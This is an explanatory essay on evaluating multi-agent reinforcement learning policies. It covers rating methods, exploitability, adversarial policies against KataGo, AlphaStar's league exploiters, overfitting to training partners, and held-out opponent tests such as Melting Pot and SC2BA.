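Soft Condorcet Optimization adjusts ratings, as Elo does, but does so to minimize the number of observed comparisons that the ranking contradicts. The Nash averaging figures come from two versions of the method, one for each set of tasks. Elo did well on both sets despite its theoretical faults, and Lanctot and colleagues call it a consistently reliable choice. Ranking by average score was best on the artificial tasks and worst on Atari, where scores from different games are hard to compare.

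These results don't show which method suits head-to-head contests. The artificial data was generated from a single correct ranking, as Elo assumes. For Atari, the "correct" ranking was the one that disagreed least with the individual games' rankings, which is close to what Soft Condorcet Optimization is designed to find. Nash averaging concentrates on the hardest tasks, so it was bound to do badly by this standard. A test with real cycles would need a different definition of success.

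Most of the methods chose their tasks and agents at random, so the study shows more about how to use results than about which matches to play. One method instead repeatedly selected a small set of tasks that represented the rest. When the artificial tasks differed a lot, it had the lowest error in finding the top three agents, at 3.7% compared with 5.0% for Elo. Lanctot and colleagues leave other ways of choosing matches to future work.

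Choosing matches carefully saves the most time when games are slow, as in StarCraft II, and would save little in Hawili and colleagues' much faster game. It can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having few training runs. When teams form cycles, a schedule that adapts to the results can also change an Elo ranking, so adaptive scheduling is safer with a rating method that doesn't depend on how often each pair meets.

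### When to leave the ranking out

A single ranking is misleading if the table contains a cycle that more games would not remove. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) argue in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* that teams in such a cycle should get similar ratings, because the results don't justify separating them. The table is more useful than any ranking here because the best choice depends on the opponent. AlphaGo's policy-network version was the one to pick against Zen, but the version with the value network was the one to pick against the policy-network version.

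Teams whose order changes from one resampled table to the next should also share a place. Researchers can then report that four methods are clearly ahead of the others without claiming that any one of the four is best.

Applying several ranking methods to the same table is an easy way to check a ranking. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest between language-model agents in situations that mix cooperation and conflict. When the six finalists played each other, Elo and the voting methods agreed on the top three. Across all entries, however, an experimental method that treated each run of a match as a separate election produced a different winner. The ranking of the finalists is therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of the whole field.

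Sometimes the order depends on the conditions. In SC2BA's paired mode, DOP and QMIX led in different scenarios, so an overall ranking is less useful to a reader choosing an algorithm for one kind of battle. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) proposes calculating a separate equilibrium for each set of conditions. In its tests, which included five driving agents under 256 configurations, this method recovered the true results more accurately than methods that assumed a consistent order.

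## Does beating every opponent in the pool make a policy hard to beat?

A policy that beats every opponent in the pool may still have a weakness that none of them exploits. Nash averaging can't reveal such a weakness, even though it is based on an equilibrium, because it uses only results between policies in the pool. Exploitability measures how much a policy would lose to the opponent that does best against it, whether or not that opponent is in the pool.

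### Always playing rock

Suppose a pool for rock, paper, scissors has two members. One always plays scissors, and the other plays scissors 60% of the time, rock 20% and paper 20%. A win earns 1 point, a loss costs 1 and a draw earns nothing. The best policy against this pool is to always play rock, which earns 0.7 points per game on average. But that policy would lose every game to an opponent that always plays paper.

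For a game between two players with opposite interests, let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected return of player 1. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

exploitability(π) = [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ] / 2

π₁ and π₂ are the policy's strategies as player 1 and player 2, such as White and Black in chess. The first term is the highest return an opponent could get as player 1 against π₂. The second is the lowest return π₁ could get against an opponent playing as player 2. The result is the average return of a best response that plays each side half the time. For the policy that always plays rock, it is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, the maximum.

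| Policy | Average return against the pool | Return against always paper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | +0.70 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half rock, a quarter paper, a quarter scissors | +0.18 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| A third of each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three policies rank in opposite orders by pool score and by exploitability. A policy with zero exploitability is part of a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can beat it on average. It may still win very little against weak players. For example, the policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability gains nothing on average, even against an opponent that always plays scissors.

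### Calculating the worst case

A program can find the best response to a frozen policy by working backwards from the end of the game. In each situation, it averages over what the player can't see and picks the action with the highest expected return. It has to cover the whole game, which soon becomes impractical as games get larger. Tic-tac-toe has only nine squares, but a version in which the players can't see each other's marks has about 20 billion states. Many of these look the same to a player, who can distinguish only about six million situations. A widely used software library ran out of memory on this game, while Rudolph and colleagues' more compact method found a best response in 27 seconds.

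According to *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020), the calculation is barely feasible for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. It is infeasible for larger games such as the no-limit version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰, and Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰.

For such games, researchers rely on trained attackers like Littman's challengers. An attacker can't do better than the best response, so its return is a lower bound on the exploitability. A successful attack proves that the policy has a weakness, but when an attack fails, the policy may still have one that the attacker didn't find.

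Timbers and colleagues attacked three simple poker bots whose exploitability they could calculate, to measure how much an attacker can miss. They compared their own attacker, which uses reinforcement learning and searches ahead, with local best response, an older method that combines a short search with a hand-written rule about poker. The figures are in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) and add up the losses from both seats, so they are twice the exploitability.

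| Bot | True loss | Found by the trained attacker | Found by local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

The trained attacker alone makes the bot that always calls look hardly worse than the one that always folds, although the calling bot's true loss is more than 1.5 times as large. Local best response happens to assume that the opponent will call, so it did well against the calling bot. Against the random bot, the trained attacker did much better. It is therefore safer to use several kinds of attacker and report the largest loss that any of them finds.

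### A Go program that loses to a weak player

The best-known attack of this kind was on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, let their attackers look up KataGo's response to any position but not the weights of its network. Training worked as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a random network, plays games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
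2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

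They then trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the patch.

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
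| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When KataGo searches 4,096 positions per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions, it needs over an hour per move on a good home computer and still loses most games to the adversary. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

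The results form a cycle, in which the attackers beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even human amateurs beat both attackers. In a pool of professionals and ordinary Go programs, KataGo would have come first, and the results would not have shown its weakness. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the attacker plays both colours equally often, its win rate of 97.3% means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of 1.

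The attack doesn't depend on access to KataGo's network. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Many players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Years of games against strong opponents are therefore weak evidence that a policy is hard to exploit.

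### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from positions that occur during the attack. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that version, even though KataGo now searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again, along with two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer. Each defence worked well against the original attacker, but not against attackers trained against the defended program.

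| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second new attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

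These figures come from different attackers, so they don't show which defence is best. Most of the attackers still captured a ring of stones, in ways a human would find only slightly different. The 91% result came from a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

The nine-round experiment tested whether beating every opponent in a pool makes a policy hard to beat. In each round, the program trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved program. When it searched at least 16 positions per move, the final program usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of its games against the final program, using less than 5% as much computation for training as the program had.

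The defence did increase the computation needed for an attack. When the program searched 4,096 positions per move, the same new attacker won only 4% of its games, and more training didn't help. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Most of the computation would go into finding the attacks, which in their experiment took 18 times as much as the defence.

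Since a different type of network had the same weakness, they suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself is unlikely to explore positions that it misjudges, because its opponent misjudges them in the same way. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute to find weaknesses by searching for game situations in which a policy does badly, without training an attacker.

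### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind had already made attackers part of AlphaStar's training for the full game of StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league of learning agents that regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents. It grew to almost 900 players in 44 days and had three kinds of agent:

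- Main agents were the ones meant to play well. They trained against themselves and against frozen players of every kind, most often those they found hardest to beat.
- Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters trained against all the frozen players, to find weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The exploiters didn't have to be good players in general. Both kinds could return to their starting networks, which were trained on human games, and look for a new strategy. A main exploiter returned once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had reached its time limit.

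Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments to test whether the exploiters were useful. The Elo ratings below come from games between the main agents and a fixed set of test opponents. For the last column, each league plays the equilibrium mixture of its players against another league's mixture, so a league scores badly if the other league can exploit it.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative performance of the league |
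|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

Both measures improve with each kind of exploiter. A second experiment, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing training opponents. The last column of its results shows an agent's win rate against the past version of itself it did worst against, averaged over training.

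| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half itself, half past versions (mostly the hardest) | 1,540 | 71% |

The mixed method's Elo rating is only 21 points higher than self-play's, which corresponds to winning slightly more than half the games. But the self-play agent typically lost most of its games against at least one of its own past versions. Agents that trained only against past versions could still beat them but had much lower Elo ratings, so a good score against past versions doesn't by itself show that an agent plays well.

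These experiments used only one map and one pairing of StarCraft's three races. The test opponents also included 20 league exploiters from the full league, which may have favoured the leagues that trained with exploiters. Even the comparison between leagues includes only strategies that some player has already learned, so it can underestimate exploitability, as can testing with a single attacker.

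AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players on the official game server. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study it for weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues accept that these games don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar if they played it repeatedly.

### Do exploitability and head-to-head results agree?

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms by both measures. They used five two-player games small enough for exact calculation: the hidden version of tic-tac-toe, three similar board games and a dice game. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three seeds each, then retrained the best five with ten new seeds each. This took 7,000 training runs of ten million steps each.

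Three of the algorithms were general-purpose policy-based methods, including PPO, which MAPPO is based on. The other four were designed for games with hidden information. PSRO, for example, builds a pool of policies by repeatedly training a best response to an equilibrium mixture of those already in the pool. In theory, this eventually removes every weakness, but each new policy needs its own training run.

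The general-purpose methods had lower exploitability than any of the specialised methods. PSRO did especially badly. In the hidden version of tic-tac-toe, only a tenth of its settings brought exploitability below 0.79, and half stayed above 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. Imperfect training is only part of the reason for the slow progress. In one of the related board games, fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability of 0.29 after 512 rounds, compared with less than 0.001 for the best methods that calculate a solution directly.

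The head-to-head results showed much the same pattern. The general-purpose methods beat or matched the others and performed about equally well against each other. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who can only run head-to-head contests, but it is not an independent check, because Rudolph and colleagues had chosen the settings for low exploitability. If they had chosen them for wins against a pool, they might have found policies like the one that always plays rock. The differences between the algorithms were also large, and algorithms closer in strength might have ranked in a different order.

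PPO probably had a poor reputation in such games because of the settings used. Its training objective can include a bonus for keeping its choices random. The best results came with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it to 0.01 or less by default. Too little randomness makes a policy predictable and therefore easier to exploit. The study doesn't show that PPO is always better, though. In Li and Wellman's negotiation game, R-NaD, one of the four specialised methods, had a much lower regret than MAPPO.

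Head-to-head results can rank policies correctly without showing how bad a policy is. Timbers and colleagues used an algorithm called A2C to train a policy for Leduc poker, a very small version of poker. A nearly optimal player won 0.72 points per game against it. A best response would have won 2.39, slightly more than the 2.37 that a best response to random play would win. Nearly optimal players win less than a best response because they avoid making mistakes but don't look for their opponent's.

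### When the worst case is unlikely

Exploitability has the opposite problem because it ignores how likely the worst case is. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player who always loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an attacker needs to beat a policy, which would distinguish the two players.

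In poker, a player who folds every hand loses to everyone, but never loses more than the compulsory bets, which average 0.75 big blinds per hand. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports that the bots that finished second and third in that year's computer poker competition were substantially more exploitable than a player who always folds. Bots that simplified the game by treating similar hands as identical lost more than 3 big blinds per hand to the opponent that exploited them most.

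Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, score a policy π by its return against f(π), where the response function f specifies which opponent π will face. The score measures exploitability if f always gives the best response to π, and it is an ordinary result against a fixed pool if f gives the same opponents for every policy. Between these extremes, f can describe an opponent that adapts imperfectly to π, such as an attacker with limited training. Davis and colleagues proved that standard learning algorithms can find the best policy for some functions of this kind, but choosing a realistic f is difficult.

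The right measure depends on what opponents can learn about the policy. If they come from a stable group and can't study the policy, as in AlphaStar's anonymous games, its average result against that group is the most useful measure. Exploitability matters more if the policy is public and never changes, because opponents can practise against a copy and anyone who finds a weakness can teach it to others, as happened with KataGo.

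Training an attacker against each team is feasible even in StarCraft. Training SC2BA's eight algorithms separately would produce 280 teams. Training one attacker against each frozen team for ten million steps would take 2.8 billion steps, less than a quarter of what paired mode requires. Every team should face the same kind of attacker with the same amount of training, and researchers should report the attacker's win rate at several stages of that training. A team that loses only after ten million steps of attacker training is harder to exploit than one that loses after 100,000, even if both eventually lose every game.

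## Do policies trained against learned opponents cope with new ones?

Most new opponents have not trained to beat a particular policy, as KataGo's attackers had, and are difficult only because they play differently from anything the policy has met. Li and colleagues argue that training against learned opponents prepares teams for this, so SC2BA should produce more adaptable teams as well as better measurements. Their experiments suggest that it prepares teams better than training against a single bot does. But a policy can also overfit to learned opponents, and only tests against players kept out of its training can reveal this.

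### SC2BA's transfer tests

Li and colleagues trained DOP and QMIX, their best policy-based and value-based methods, either against the built-in bot or in mixed mode, and tested both versions against the bot. On 8m, 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m, the mixed-mode teams learned to win sooner. On 8m, the teams trained against the bot eventually reached a 100% win rate, and the mixed-mode teams finished slightly behind.

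The mixed-mode teams had already trained against the bot, which was one of the nine opponents in their pool. They met it in only about a ninth of their battles, or roughly 220,000 of two million steps if all battles last equally long. Much of what they learned from the eight frozen teams must therefore have worked against the bot too. If the pool had excluded the bot, this would have tested the teams against an unfamiliar opponent.

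Li and colleagues trained all eight algorithms in paired mode, in mixed mode and against the bot, which gave 24 teams per scenario. Each of the 16 teams from paired and mixed mode then played all eight bot-trained teams. On average, the teams from both modes beat the bot-trained ones, and paired mode did slightly better. Li and colleagues think this is because opponents that keep adapting force a team to learn more varied tactics. When they compared the teams' joint actions over 100 episodes, they found the most variety in paired mode. However, variety alone isn't a sign of skill, since a team that acts at random would have even more.

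The paired-mode teams' slight advantage may come from longer training. In the main experiments, paired mode lasts ten million steps and mixed mode two million, and Li and colleagues don't report using equal lengths for this comparison. If they used the standard lengths, this advantage is weak evidence for paired mode. The advantage of mixed mode over bot training is more convincing, because both normally last two million steps.

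The choice of test opponents is a bigger problem, because all of them had trained against the bot. Leroy and colleagues had already found that teams trained this way do worst against other learned teams. In SC2BA's test, these opponents were also facing unfamiliar teams, so their losses may show how badly they cope with new opponents rather than how well the tested teams do. The mixed-mode teams may also have met these opponents in training. Li and colleagues mention training against the bot as one way to prepare frozen teams, and if they prepared the training pool this way and reused the same networks in the test, the opponents weren't new to the mixed-mode teams.

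Playing the eight paired-mode teams against the eight mixed-mode teams would have compared the two modes directly, with 64 more pairings and no further training. Testing how well the teams generalise would also require opponents that neither group had faced, such as MAPPO teams.

### Overfitting to a training partner

A policy overfits when it learns details of its training that don't hold elsewhere. In multi-agent training, those details include the habits of the other players. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with a test called joint-policy correlation:

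1. Train two players together, and repeat the training several times with different random seeds.
2. Let player 1 from each run play 100 episodes with player 2 from every run, and record the average sum of their returns.
3. Calculate D, the average for players that trained together, and O, the average for players from separate runs.
4. Calculate the proportional loss, (D − O) / D.

The main example was laser tag on a grid. A player who hits the other twice with a light beam earns a point and sends the other back to a starting position. Neither player can see the whole map. In two variants without tagging, the players collect apples (gathering) or each earn a point when both reach their destinations (pathfinding).

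| Game | Trained together | Separate runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% |

In laser tag, players who had trained apart scored fewer hits in total than players who had trained together, perhaps because each had learned where to find its usual opponent. A difference in method can't explain the drop, because all the players in a game used the same algorithm and settings. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that performance hardly fell in gathering and pathfinding because players in those games don't need to coordinate.

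Training against more varied partners reduced the problem. Lanctot and colleagues used a faster approximation of PSRO that trains policies at several levels in parallel, each against a mixture of policies from its own and lower levels. With ten levels, the loss fell to 5.5% on the smallest laser tag map and 15% on the largest. On the largest map, the loss was already down to 25% with three levels and 16% with five, so most of the benefit came from the first few levels.

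The extra variety helped on the largest laser tag map, where the average score between separate runs rose from 5.7 to 15.9, while the score between players from the same run fell only from 20.2 to 18.7. But in gathering and pathfinding, where there was little overfitting to remove, the new policies scored lower with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

Joint-policy correlation can't detect overfitting in a symmetrical contest scored only by wins and losses. Suppose QMIX trains against QMIX on 3m in ten separate runs. The red teams win about half their games against the blue teams they trained with. They also win about half against blue teams from other runs, because both sides are equally unprepared for each other, so the average stays at 50% however much the teams have overfitted. To detect overfitting, researchers would have to play the teams against a common set of new opponents and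 compare their results with those of teams that had trained differently.

Coping with a new opponent can also include taking advantage of its mistakes. In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its past strategies. Neural fictitious self-play eventually reached a lower exploitability, but the other two methods won more against fixed players. Lanctot and colleagues think the policies from those two methods had learned in training to recognise and take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. A policy chosen for its low exploitability may therefore do worse against an ordinary new opponent than a more exploitable policy would.

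### Melting Pot

Melting Pot, the test suite in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), tests agents with players they never met during training, just as researchers test image classifiers on images left out of training. It has 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Agents can train in each game for any length of time, but they can't learn during the test.

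A scenario mixes m players from the trained group with some of the held-out players. The score is the average return of the trained group alone:

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m

The held-out players' policies are frozen. In some scenarios the trained group is in the majority and has to cope with a few held-out players. In others it is in the minority and has to fit in with how they play.

Some of the games are contests between teams, but in many, one player's gain isn't another's loss. In Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, which grow poorly when a nearby river is dirty. Cleaning the river benefits everyone but takes time away from harvesting. If researchers ranked players by who collected most in each game, a player who never cleaned could come first, although a group of such players would soon have few berries to harvest. When the trained group is large, its average reward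 reflects this shortage.

To make a held-out player, the designers choose a behaviour, train a network with a reward for that behaviour, and check the result in 10 to 30 episodes. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and connect them with a short program. One player in Clean Up, for example, cleans only when others are cleaning. People still decide which styles of play the test includes, even though the skills are learned through reinforcement learning.

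Leibo and colleagues tested three algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, training each agent for a billion steps. They also trained "prosocial" versions, whose players shared their rewards. In two coordination games, Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE scored about as well in training as the selfish versions, but in the test scenarios they scored closer to random players. Because they had learned alongside only cooperative players, less cooperative strangers could take advantage of them. Selfish training isn't a general solution, however, because in Clean Up only the prosocial versions learned to do significantly better than random play.

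For comparison, Leibo and colleagues also trained A3C agents directly in the test scenarios, against the held-out players. In Running with Scissors (a version of rock, paper, scissors played on a map) and King of the Hill, these agents didn't always get the highest scores, because the held-out players were too strong for a beginner to learn from. In self-play, the opponents start out weak and improve with the learner. This is good evidence for training against learning opponents, since some policies trained this way did better against strong, unfamiliar players than policies that had trained against those players.

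The advantage didn't extend to every game. In Capture the Flag, the agents trained by self-play scored far below those trained in the test scenarios. Each algorithm also had only one training run per game, so small differences between algorithms could be due to random seeds.

### A contest won by a hand-written policy

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest that used four of Melting Pot's games. In the first stage, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios. In the next stage, 23 teams received scores on 12 held-out scenarios and had ten days to adjust their entries. The final ranking used 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes each. Eight of the 23 finalists scored above the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), an expanded version of the suite.

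Nearly a quarter of the final test was not completely new, because its 51 scenarios included the 12 practice ones. The entrants couldn't see the held-out players' code, but they could keep changes that raised their scores against those players. The organisers had also designed the held-out scenarios to resemble the public ones, which makes the test fairer but limits it to new examples of familiar situations.

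The winning entry followed rules written by hand for each game. The contest can still be a good test of adaptability, because a held-out test measures how a policy performs, whatever method produced it. But a good result is not evidence that reinforcement learning, or any particular choice of training opponents, leads to more general policies.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined in *Beyond the high score* whether the best entries were the most cooperative. They used the organisers' labels for the skills each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, to estimate how well each entry did when a skill was required and when it wasn't. The leading entries did especially well when a scenario required none of the skills, while some lower-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and following conventions. An entry could apparently rank high without being unusually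 good at cooperating with strangers.

The estimates are rough because some skills were needed in only a few scenarios. The analysis also kept only seven of the 16 labels, those associated with lower scores. Still, the analysis shows why an average over held-out scenarios should be broken down by type.

### Seen and unseen StarCraft teams

*SLICR* tests policies in StarCraft against learned opponents they didn't face in training. On each of three SMAC-HARD maps, it trains policies against five opponents and holds out five others for testing. It reports win rates as medians over ten training runs.

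| Map | Opponents in training | Unseen opponents | Win rate, seen | Win rate, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 2 VDN, 3 QMIX | 5 QTRAN | 99% | 89% |
| 2s3z | 2 VDN, 3 built-in AI (level 8) | 2 QMIX, 3 built-in AI (level 10) | 98% | 98% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 VDN, 2 QMIX | 5 QTRAN | 100% | 86% |

The method trains a network to summarise, in 32 numbers, what a unit has seen and done so far. During training, other networks use this summary to reconstruct the opponents' observations and actions and to predict their next five actions. The summary must therefore contain information about how the opponents play. In a battle, each unit's policy receives that unit's summary as an extra input, so it can respond differently to different opponents.

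A simpler version without the summary did almost as well in StarCraft, winning 87%, 92% and 87% of games against the unseen opponents. Recognising the opponent mattered much more in a football exercise where one attacker tries to score against five defenders and a goalkeeper. Against unseen defences, the full method scored 37 goals in 100 episodes, compared with 14 for the simpler version.

These win rates look much better than QMIX's on 3m, which fell from 99% to 1% when SMAC-HARD changed the enemy's script. But the unseen teams probably differed less from the training opponents than those scripts did. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are closely related value-based methods and may produce similar tactics. On 2s3z, three of the five unseen opponents were the built-in AI at a higher difficulty level. They may not have been new, because Michalski and colleagues had found that changing this level made no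 difference in the original SMAC. The level might matter on SMAC-HARD's maps, which are different, but the identical win rates of 98% fit this explanation.

Policies trained against learned teams can still lose most of their games against new ones. *SLICR* compares its method with LIAM, an earlier way of modelling opponents. On the 3s_vs_3z map, when each unit had its own policy, LIAM won about 60% of games against the teams seen in training and 10% against unseen teams, while the new method won 100% and about 80%. Part of this difference comes from the reward, which the new method bases on a logical formula instead of the usual points for damage and kills. On this map, that change alone raised the win rate against unseen opponents by as much as 35 percentage points.

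The football experiments had a more varied set of held-out opponents. The training defences were trained with IPPO and used three styles: staying close to the penalty area, defending further forward, and pressing the player with the ball. A small extra reward encouraged each style. The unseen defences were trained with MAPPO and included a fourth style, in which each defender guards a zone. In one version of the exercise, the attacker scored 44 goals per 100 episodes against the unseen defences and 40 against the training defences. The unseen defences may have been weaker, so a small gap between seen and unseen scores doesn't prove that a policy generalises well.

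None of these experiments included a team trained only against the bot. They show that some policies trained against learned teams can beat new ones, but not that learned teams are better training opponents than a varied set of scripts.

### Choosing the held-out opponents

A good held-out set for a StarCraft contest would contain several kinds of opponents, because each can reveal a different form of overfitting in, for example, a team trained on 3m against frozen QMIX and VDN teams.

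| Held-out opponents | What a lower win rate would suggest |
|---|---|
| QMIX and VDN teams from new training runs | The team has adapted to the particular networks in its pool |
| MAPPO and DOP teams | It has adapted to habits that QMIX and VDN teams share |
| Teams rewarded for retreating, flanking or waiting | It has adapted to one style of fighting |

Opponents from new training runs of the same algorithm are the easiest to add, but they may all have the same weaknesses. Opponents from other algorithms help only if they play differently, which researchers should check by watching battles or comparing the teams' actions. Rewarding particular styles, as in the football experiments, makes opponents more likely to differ. Scripted opponents like those in SMAC-HARD are also useful.

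The number of opponents matters as well as their variety. If a team's true win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, its average over five opponents has a 95% confidence interval of about ±19 points, no matter how many games it plays against each. With 20 opponents, the interval shrinks to about ±7 points. These figures assume that the opponents are a random sample of those the team might meet, and five runs of QTRAN are not such a sample.

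Researchers also need to check whether a team does worse against new opponents because they are unfamiliar or because they are stronger. Suppose a team wins 90% of games against its training pool and 70% against the held-out set. Researchers could train a second team directly against the held-out set, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps. If the second team wins 72% of its games against that set, the held-out opponents are harder to beat, and not having trained against them made little difference to the first team's win rate. If it wins 95%, the first team's lack of experience with them probably lowered its win rate by about 25 percentage points.

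A comparison of training modes should use the same held-out opponents and the same number of training steps for each mode. If researchers use results against those opponents to make any decision before the final test, such as choosing settings or when to stop training, they need a new set of opponents for that test.
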